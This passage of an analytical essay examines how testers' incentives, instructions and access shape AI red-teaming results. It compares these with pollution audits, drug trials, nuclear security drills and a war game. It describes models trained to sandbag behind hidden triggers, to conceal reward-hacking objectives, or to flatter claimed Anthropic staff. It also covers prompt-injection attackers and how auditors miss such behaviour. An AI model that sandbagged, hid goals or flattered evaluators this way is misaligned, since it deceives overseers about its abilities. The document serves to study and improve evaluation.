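AI models can share blind spots too, which matters because they often grade the results of red teaming. *RADAR* (2025) describes how an AI evaluator misses more harmful responses when they come from a model in its own family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared a panel's verdicts on 318 runs with and without the judge that had scored its own behaviour. Every verdict that changed when that judge was removed went from safe to misaligned.

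The effect may be small in practice. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took four models that shared a vendor with one of three AI judges, and replaced that judge with one from another company. The share of behaviour rated safe fell by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. However, the other two judges stayed on the panel, which limited how much one replacement could change a verdict. The result is therefore much more reassuring about mixed panels than about a developer that uses only its own model as the judge.

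### Arguing towards a conclusion

Testers who find the right evidence can still interpret it too favorably. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes writing a safety case, the structured argument a developer uses to claim that a system is safe enough, as motivated reasoning. A developer building a case for its own product risks reasoning toward a particular answer rather than an accurate one.

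The bias can start before any test runs, when developers choose the task. They can't safely let a model carry out a real cyberattack, so they use a stand-in. A team that expects the model to be harmless may, without faking any results, choose an unusually difficult task, see the model fail, and conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning people to argue against the safety case, first within the company and then outside it. They compare this to a court, where the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a court also has a judge who works for neither side. A developer that commissions the criticism and then decides whether it has answered that criticism also acts as the judge. The critics also need enough access to make a proper case, and the developer controls that access.

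Barrett later supervised an attempt at this kind of criticism, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and some awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini did not have both. Six reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, and spent about four person-months on the case.

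The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and had given little evidence that causing it would require exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported a narrow claim about Gemini's performance on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim about what it could do once deployed. These gaps in the argument do not show that Gemini was dangerous.

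The reviewers' mindset may have affected their own reasoning too. Their other historical example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code. But they had set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, which this loss did not meet. They also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Critics with the opposite bias can find what a developer overlooks, but their work also needs to be checked.

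### Choosing what to test and what to publish

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that AI companies largely control testing, from its scope to the interpretation of the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that commercial pressure can lead safety teams to narrow a test or approve a release early. Interviews with red teamers can help check this claim.

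A test may be narrow for innocent reasons, such as a feature that isn't ready in time or a contract that prevents outsiders from seeing a customer's data. It does harm when readers mistake it for a broad test. A developer can make that mistake less likely by publishing the planned scope in advance and publishing its reasons for any later change.

Selective reporting is the distortion most open to bad faith, and even a small omission can badly mislead readers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 10,000 or one in 20,000, and a tester runs 520 prompts to help find out which. By Kaur's formulas, a run with no harmful answers lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while a run with exactly one nearly doubles them. A developer that published ten runs with no harmful answers and left out one run with a single harmful answer would have withheld more evidence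 than it released.

A developer might withhold bad results without meaning to deceive. Some results contain dangerous details, and others come from faulty tests. But if staff look for faults only when the results are bad, they will discard more bad results than good ones, and the published record will look much as it would if they had deliberately hidden the bad ones.

Developers can also train on the test without meaning to. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents software that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect, warns that when the same people build a system and its benchmark, the benchmark "implicitly encodes the system's strengths". The builders think to test the cases they remember designing for. The developers of AgentTrust kept rules written for artificial test cases out of the working product, tested it on a separate set of 630 scenarios, and invited others to write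 more. Outside tests can have the same problem if the developer sees the prompts, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends testing in secure environments where the company cannot watch.

### The case for outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the fullest case for bringing in outsiders. It proposes that third parties with deep access to non-public information should verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Its main reasons are that developers have limited ability to foresee the risks their systems create outside the company, and that their incentives conflict with careful judgement. Outsiders can challenge groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. An auditor who works with several companies can also recognise a problem at one that has already appeared at another.

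The proposal has four levels of assurance, and the lower ones address only some of the distortions. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying the model and reading a limited set of internal documents. Their fresh view helps with blind spots, but they take most of the company's claims on trust and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second level, they spend months interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's tests, which should expose a developer that reports only its favourable results. The paper's very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level and $1 million or more for the second. In January 2026, the paper described the top two levels, which aim to catch deliberate deception, as not yet feasible.

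*Frontier AI Auditing* cites safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and developers then fixed. These cases show that outsiders can add something, but not whether they found more than the developers' own staff would have found with the same extra time. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from greater demand for audits.

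Williams and Scurrell go further and call self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". Their evidence is a collection of harms from 2017 to 2026 that developers failed to prevent. But the collection has no comparison group of systems that outsiders tested, so it can't show how many of the harms an outsider would have caught. One of the three failures they blame on internal evaluation is that it happens before release, while some harms build up over months of use. An outside test before release would miss those harms too. No testing can "ensure" safety if that means ruling out rare failures. The weaker claim, that in-house testing is not enough by itself, has much better support.

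### What developers do better

In-house testers have advantages that independence can't replace. Besides knowing the model, they can test where intellectual property or legal concerns make outside testing impractical, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. They can also start long before there is a usable product, watch the model change from week to week, and report a flaw directly to the person who can fix it.

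Suppose, in the invented example of the extra hour, that an outsider with less access has a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw, compared with the insider's 2%. The outsider's hour is then worth 0.005 × 80 = 0.4 to society, less than its cost of 0.5, while the insider's is still worth 1.6. Society would do better to persuade the developer to keep testing than to replace its testers with outsiders who have no conflict of interest but little access. This would change if the insiders had already found everything they were likely to notice, because their chance of finding another flaw would then fall well below 2%.

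Part of the insiders' advantage exists only because developers restrict what outsiders can see. The DeepMind reviewers had little contact with the company and spent some of their time reconstructing risk analyses that may already have existed there. If outsiders with full access performed as well as insiders, the argument from access would favour giving outsiders that access. But insiders also have months of experience working with a model, which outsiders would still lack.

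Reputation and liability may also lead developers to test thoroughly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests that the long-term damage from releasing a risky model could give companies stronger reasons for safety than short-term competition implies. In the invented example, this damage would raise the developer's share of the harm above 30, and at 45 the extra hour would be worthwhile. The argument works best when users can recognise a failure and know whom to blame. It is weaker for delayed or untraceable harms, and for accidents that damage a whole industry, because competitors share the loss of trust with the company responsible. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole nuclear industry.

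Concern for its reputation can also give a company a reason to look for flaws before its customers find them, yet discourage it from reporting what it finds. This concern may therefore make in-house discovery and stress testing more thorough but the published results less reliable. Researchers could study this by comparing how much companies tested, and how much they disclosed, before and after a change in liability law.

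### What outsiders stand to gain or lose

Outside evaluators also have interests that can bias their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that assessors depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, so they may avoid findings that could put it at risk. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues add that when companies can choose among evaluators, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business, an effect that researchers have tried to measure in other fields. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that fear of legal trouble can lead evaluators to test less or soften their conclusions. It also calls excluding everyone who has had ties to a developer impractical.

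Besides these pressures towards leniency, testers can face pressure to raise alarm. A dramatic failure can bring a researcher publications, attention and funding, while a careful search that finds nothing rarely does. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not earn more for favourable results or for finding more failures. If a flaw would cause 15 units of harm and delaying release would cause 20, the flaw does not justify the delay, but a tester who benefits from alarm has little reason to point this out. The two pressures may partly cancel out in a particular person, but a reader cannot know whether they do.

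Who finds a flaw matters less if other people can reproduce it. A sceptic can rerun a published attack to see whether it works, although the finder may still exaggerate how serious it is. A report that testers found nothing is harder to check, because its value depends on how widely and how hard they looked. A developer's conflict of interest therefore casts more doubt on its claims of safety than on the flaws it admits to.

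Comparing past in-house and outside tests can't show how much a tester's employer matters, because the two groups usually also differ in access, time and background. A fairer study would recruit people with similar skills for both groups and give them the same model snapshot, documents and hours. Judges would then decide whether each reported flaw was real and how serious it was, without knowing who had reported it. Repeating the study with less access for both groups would show how much of any difference came from what the testers could see.

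## Experiments on how instructions and access change what testers find

In the AI experiments closest to that study, researchers varied the instructions, the access and the kind of tester, but not who employed the testers. A developer usually controls all three in its own campaigns, so the experiments help show how much its choices can change the findings even when every tester is honest.

### Rewriting the instructions

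In a 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier examples, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, how precisely they named a harm, whether they gave examples or definitions, and what they offered testers in return. Some only told people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Instructions for people often prohibited certain actions, whereas those for AI agents often told them to ignore ethical limits. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore ask testers to do very different things.

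To see how much this matters, the researchers ran an experiment using only AI agents as testers. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added making a particular poison.

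This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers aimed them at five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total, of which 20,812 produced a usable response. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

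| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

For two of the three harms, more detailed instructions succeeded less often. Psychological harm was the exception, and its results alone explain why intermediate instructions did worst overall. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models tested, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the more detailed ones about 5%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that explicitly naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals.

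The versions differed in the harm they named as well as in their level of detail. For autonomy, the intermediate version was about copyright infringement, and the specific version was about reproducing a long passage from a particular novel. Because the researchers tried only one such sequence for each kind of harm, they can't separate the effect of precision from that of switching to a harm that is easier or harder to elicit from the models.

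Other features of the instructions were associated with larger differences. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. If including examples caused the higher success rate, a developer that dropped them between two campaigns could record a third fewer successes without making its model any safer.

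However, the evidence that they caused it is fairly weak. The researchers set the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves and ran every combination with every template, so, as with random assignment, other differences between the templates can't explain the effects of those two factors. For length, examples and definitions, they only compared templates that already differed. Two of the five original templates contained examples and two contained definitions, so each of these comparisons is between two templates and three others that also differ in many other ways. When a stronger proprietary model did the rewriting and the attacks, the effects of examples and definitions were in the same directions as before, but neither was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for other differences between templates.

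Feffer and colleagues also found that the kind of harm testers looked for affected their success nearly as much as the model they attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

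This near-tie depends on which models are included. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack, the figure for the target model rose to about 5.7. The figure for the kind of harm is also rough because it is based on only three kinds of harm.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm may reduce success by triggering safety refusals, which would be less of a problem for a human tester who had agreed to the work. They say their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. They also measured success rates, which have the weaknesses that Chouldechova and colleagues identify, and did not count how many different flaws each set of instructions uncovered, which would matter more for discovery.

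### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers have run auditing games to learn what testers miss. In these games, one team plants a flaw in a model, and people who did not build the model try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training measures success, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. People who know nothing about how a model was made can therefore uncover something its makers have hidden. But four teams working on one model are too few to separate the effect of their access from that of their skill or luck. The game also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't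 measure false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models and changed what the testers could do partway through. The game, a project of the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, was about sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. The builders (the paper's "red team") prepared five models for the testers (its "blue team"). Two of the models performed below their real ability unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were innocent, but the builders gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to make them look suspicious.

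The testers first had 160 person-hours to study the models. They could read the models' answers, try new prompts and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit to deploy.

The testers then had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models on a few correct answers. Training Cedar on a single example improved its scores so sharply that the testers recognised it had been sandbagging. They also became less suspicious of one model that was not sandbagging, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other model that was. They ended with two right out of five, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin.

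The move from one to two is poor evidence that the extra access helped, because the same people had also had more time to study the same models. In a more informative later analysis, the researchers found that training on one correct example of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it worked better for revealing what a model could do than for proving that the model had been hiding it. An assessment of dangerous abilities may only need to reveal them. An outside evaluator who isn't allowed to train the model could miss an ability that the developer's own staff could quickly bring out.

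The testers also had limited time. They never trained one of the innocent models, and they did not train the second sandbagger on the only task where it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think both steps would probably have led to the right verdicts, although they formed this view after learning the answers. They also point out that their builders trained the models to deceive, as a malicious developer might. Models that come to sandbag by accident could be easier to catch.

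Games with human testers are hard to repeat, since testers who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the tester. They made 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

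With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The researchers also let the agent give the model raw text to continue, which can bring out things that the model conceals when answering as an assistant. This made almost no difference on its own, but success rose to 58.0% when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for the technique.

Tools that gave access to the models' internal workings had mixed effects. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 points. The agent often failed to use the tools it had, and in two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, it never tried it. It also pursued false leads from other tools.

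A developer that gives an evaluator deeper access may therefore learn little more from the test unless the evaluator also has good tools and time to learn them. More capable agents might use the same access better. The scoring was also lenient, because one right answer among ten guesses counted as a success, and every model in the set had a problem to find, so the test did not penalize flagging a model that had none.

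One hidden behaviour would be especially hard for a developer's staff to notice. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and access to the model's internals did not help. When the agent could have the model write messages as if it were the user, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. In many of these messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

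None of these games compares testers who built a model with testers who did not. The organisers separated the builders from the testers so that the testers would not know the answer, and in the sandbagging game both groups belonged to the same project. The games therefore measure how well uninformed people or agents can search, not what independence adds.

### Comparing people, experts and automated attackers

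*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest controlled comparison with human testers. In the study, 71 people tested an AI shopping assistant both with and without help from AI agents, which suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Because the same people worked under both conditions, the gap can't come from one group being more skilled.

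The AI's help also led people to try a wider range of attacks, but its suggestions influenced what they tried next and sometimes narrowed their choices. People often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with few changes. An organiser can therefore steer human testers, too, through what it gives them. A developer that gave outside testers an assistant like this would influence their judgement as well as their instructions.

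Automated attackers can now outdo people at some kinds of stress testing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. During training, OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the models it attacked for resisting. On scenarios from a late-2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors had.

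OpenAI did not assign people and machines to the task at random. The human attacks came from the earlier competition, and the people and machines worked under different conditions. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the people when it produced a single attack, and did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, so some of the machines' advantage may come from this feedback. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many inexperienced people, who lower the human average, while automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches succeeded more often on most of its hacking challenges, though people sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning. It compared users' sessions, so the people who automated their attacks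 may also have been more skilled.

Automation could give developers an advantage over outside testers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models and found that attack success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A developer can attack a new model with its own strongest model, which outsiders may not have. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to evaluate them, so a model's good result against GPT-Red may partly reflect having been trained against it.

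Good comparisons of experts with ordinary people are harder to find, partly because researchers can't assign expertise at random. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of 92 people who wrote jailbreaks, used participants' ratings of themselves to separate novices from experts, and acknowledges that these ratings may be biased. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) avoided the problem by having a language model write attacks in the character of different people. Simulated red-teaming experts succeeded with 16% of their attacks, about 45% more often than the baseline method. Simulated ordinary users succeeded less often than the baseline, but their prompts were more varied. This fits the idea that experts suit stress testing and a mixed group suits discovery, but the evidence comes only from a language model imitating these people.

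### Testers with something to gain

Payment is one of the thirteen dimensions Feffer and colleagues identified. Human testers in the exercises they reviewed earned from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work, and some could earn more by doing well. The researchers couldn't vary payment in their own experiment because AI agents don't work for money.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents data for training models to prioritise some instructions over others, describes 127 paid red teamers who each attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. The bounty for successful attacks on a combination grew by $30 for each person working on it, so it was $510 for the usual 17 people. The bounties were meant to make people try hard on difficult tasks and to discourage them from sharing their methods. The red teamers made more attempts per task against the better-defended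 systems but succeeded less often. Every combination had a bounty, so the results can't show how much less people would have found for a flat fee.

Rewards can also distort the search for flaws. Wallace and colleagues warn that an AI attacker can "cheat" by changing parts of a scenario that no real attacker could reach. They gave GPT-Red no reward for invalid attacks and used software and other AI models to detect them. An organiser who pays people for each flaw they find needs similar checks.

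In both examples, testers gain by finding failures, whereas a developer's staff may gain when a model passes. A limited search found no AI experiment that randomly gave some testers a stake in the result and others none. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run using planted flaws. Researchers could give every tester the same mix of models with and without planted flaws, and promise a randomly chosen half a bonus for each model that passes, much as researchers in other fields have varied who pays an inspector. They could then compare how many flaws each group missed and how many false alarms it raised. A small bonus would probably understate the pressure on an employee whose company is waiting to launch a product, so finding no difference between the groups would be only weak evidence that this pressure doesn't affect testing.

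## Studies of paid and in-house testers in other fields

Economists have run such an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit from an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, sample the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and report to the state regulator, which can fine or close a plant that exceeds the limits. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. These firms are called third-party auditors, but they are second parties on the scale that Longpre and colleagues use for AI.

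The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite the system's safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

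*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator in two regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants for a changed audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

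Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

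"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings were over the limit, but in the re-checks 59% were. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining. A stricter comparison of these firms' readings with the re-checks showed a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and was not statistically significant.

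About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This may be because accurate reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to change. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

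### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new system got central payment, random assignment and re-checking together, so the experiment cannot show how much each would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail without the others. A firm with a reputation for leniency would still win work if a central fund paid the auditors but factories chose them. A factory could bribe its auditor, even one the researchers had assigned, if nobody re-checked the readings.

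The evidence for the separate effects of accuracy pay and re-checks is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made the reports more truthful, provided nothing else changed at the same time for the plants under the new system. Re-checks may also have had an effect of their own, though the evidence is tentative. Auditors who had recently faced one at a plant under the usual system then reported more accurately at such plants. Higher income alone is an unlikely explanation, since firms working under both systems had the extra money whichever system they were reporting under.

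Duflo and colleagues therefore did not test what would happen if a regulator changed only who pays the auditor. They cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. It compared the credit ratings that companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. But nobody assigned the payments at random, so other differences between the agencies may have contributed.

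### Companies that pay for their own trials

Medicine offers much more data but no random assignment. Drug and device companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared these trials with others and combines their results.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference. Nineteen papers compared how large the benefits were, but Lundh and colleagues could not combine them because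 the papers reported their data in different ways and their results varied.

Bias is one explanation for the pattern, but there are others. A company drops many unpromising drugs before it pays for a large trial, so the products it tests may be better than those that universities study. Large trials are also more likely to detect a modest benefit, and companies can afford them. On the other hand, a company can favour its product even in an honest, well-run trial by choosing a comparison it expects to turn out well, such as one with a placebo or a poor dose of a rival drug.

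Lundh and colleagues checked whether poor methods could explain the pattern. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that these checks cannot explain the industry bias. That is plausible, but the checks cover how researchers ran a trial, not how promising the product was beforehand, so they can't rule out that companies test better products.

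Sponsored studies were also less likely than other studies to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain by sponsors having better drugs, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. But the finding rests on only six papers, and the interval comes close to 1, which would mean no difference.

### One company on both sides of an attack

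Unlike the auditors in Gujarat and the drug researchers, who mostly take measurements, a red team has to attack. The nearest parallel to red teaming is the mock assaults that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to test security at nuclear power plants. Attackers try to reach equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop them.

Until 2001, the mock attackers were police officers or guards from the nuclear industry, sometimes from the plant being tested. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, almost half of the plants tested between 1991 and 2001 failed to stop the attackers from simulating damage that could have led to a meltdown. The attackers' conflict of interest did not prevent these failures from being exposed, although a more determined team might have exposed more.

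After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that it needed better-trained mock attackers. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, describes what followed. Industry representatives objected to a single permanent team because they feared that practice would make it more skilled than the attackers that plants had to be able to stop. The NRC's staff estimated that running its own team would take 40 new employees and miss the deadline, so the commissioners let the industry supply the attackers. The Department of Energy had also offered a team, but the staff left this offer out of the written options, and the chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing about it.

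In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to run the team. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest". Critics worried that the attackers might go easy on their colleagues. An NRC official also wondered whether they might be more aggressive at plants guarded by Wackenhut's competitors.

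The NRC replied that it chose the targets, approved the attack plans and judged the results, and that its contractors followed the attackers throughout. One commissioner pointed out that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had a worse conflict. Wackenhut argued that any security company in the industry would face the same suspicion. The trade association promised the NRC that the head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guard division, that the team would include guards from competitors, and that no attacker would take part in a test of his or her home plant.

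The inspector general considered these steps reasonable but found that they could not guarantee separation. They were voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them. The trade association could check who was on the team, but had to rely on the chief executive's account of who reported to whom. An employee on loan to the association may also have given a plant's owner early notice of a test date. In March 2006 the manager responsible for keeping the two sides apart moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

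Investigators watched three exercises and saw no sign of cheating, but three is a small sample, and an attacker who is slightly less inventive than usual would be hard to spot. The inquiry did not compare the team's success rate against Wackenhut's guards with its rate against competitors' guards. That comparison would have been more informative, as long as it allowed for differences between the plants.

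Congress had meanwhile required the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, to mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results of these exercises. But the act let the NRC decide what was necessary and appropriate, and did not bar a guard company from supplying the attackers. The NRC's archived *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* still names Wackenhut as manager of the attacking team, and describes a clear separation between attackers and guards as a requirement.

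### A war game with a schedule to keep

The attackers in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, wanted to fight harder than the organisers allowed, whereas critics of the nuclear exercises feared that the attackers would hold back. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, with computer simulations and more than 13,000 real personnel, to test its own ideas about how to win wars quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the "Red" side, a rogue force in the Persian Gulf, against the American "Blue" side.

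Van Riper's secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public in 2024. According to the report, the plan for analysing the exercise defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, a list that did not include rejecting it.

Early in the game, Red struck first and sank much of the Blue fleet. A retired naval officer who assessed the simulated hits judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers counted only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They based that number on what Blue needed to continue. They also restricted Red in other ways before and after the strike, and Van Riper rated how much each restriction would affect any assessment of the concepts.

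| Restriction on Red | Reason the organisers gave at the time | Effect, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue forces arriving before the official start | Blue could not revise its orders during that period | Moderate |
| No major attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No chemical weapons | Their use did not fit the Red commander's character; later, Blue's response would be too secret for the exercise | Significant |
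| Orders to Red's units from the exercise director, from 29 July | Blue was not ready for landings that had to match live events | Very significant |

On the director's orders, Red switched on radars so that Blue could find and destroy Red's air defences. Controllers also scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four. Van Riper considered several other departures from realism minor, such as a simulated press that rarely challenged Blue.

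General William Kernan, who headed the command, answered him at a press briefing that September. In the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan argues that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise. The command wanted to know, for instance, whether a commander could plan a raid quickly with new communications tools, and whether the raid succeeded mattered less. It also had live troops to consider. Some transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, which a simulated chemical attack would have used up. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, but regretted having promised "free play".

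Kernan also gave reasons to doubt Red's early victory. The real ships had to use training lanes close to shore, so the software had moved the simulated ships there too, within easy reach of Red. The organisers had switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. A navy would not normally fight in that position or without those defences, so the sinking was poor evidence against the concepts.

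Both men could be right. Restarting the game sensibly avoided wasting thousands of people's time, and it let the command test its planning tools. But from 29 July onwards, the game could not show whether the concepts would defeat an enemy who was free to adapt. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless describes the event as its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far. Kernan, however, told reporters that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward and that the other two needed more work.

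This one game cannot show whether a wish to see the concepts succeed influenced the controllers. An organiser with no stake in the concepts would have faced the same shortage of time and aircraft, and might have made many of the same changes.

### How far the cases apply to AI

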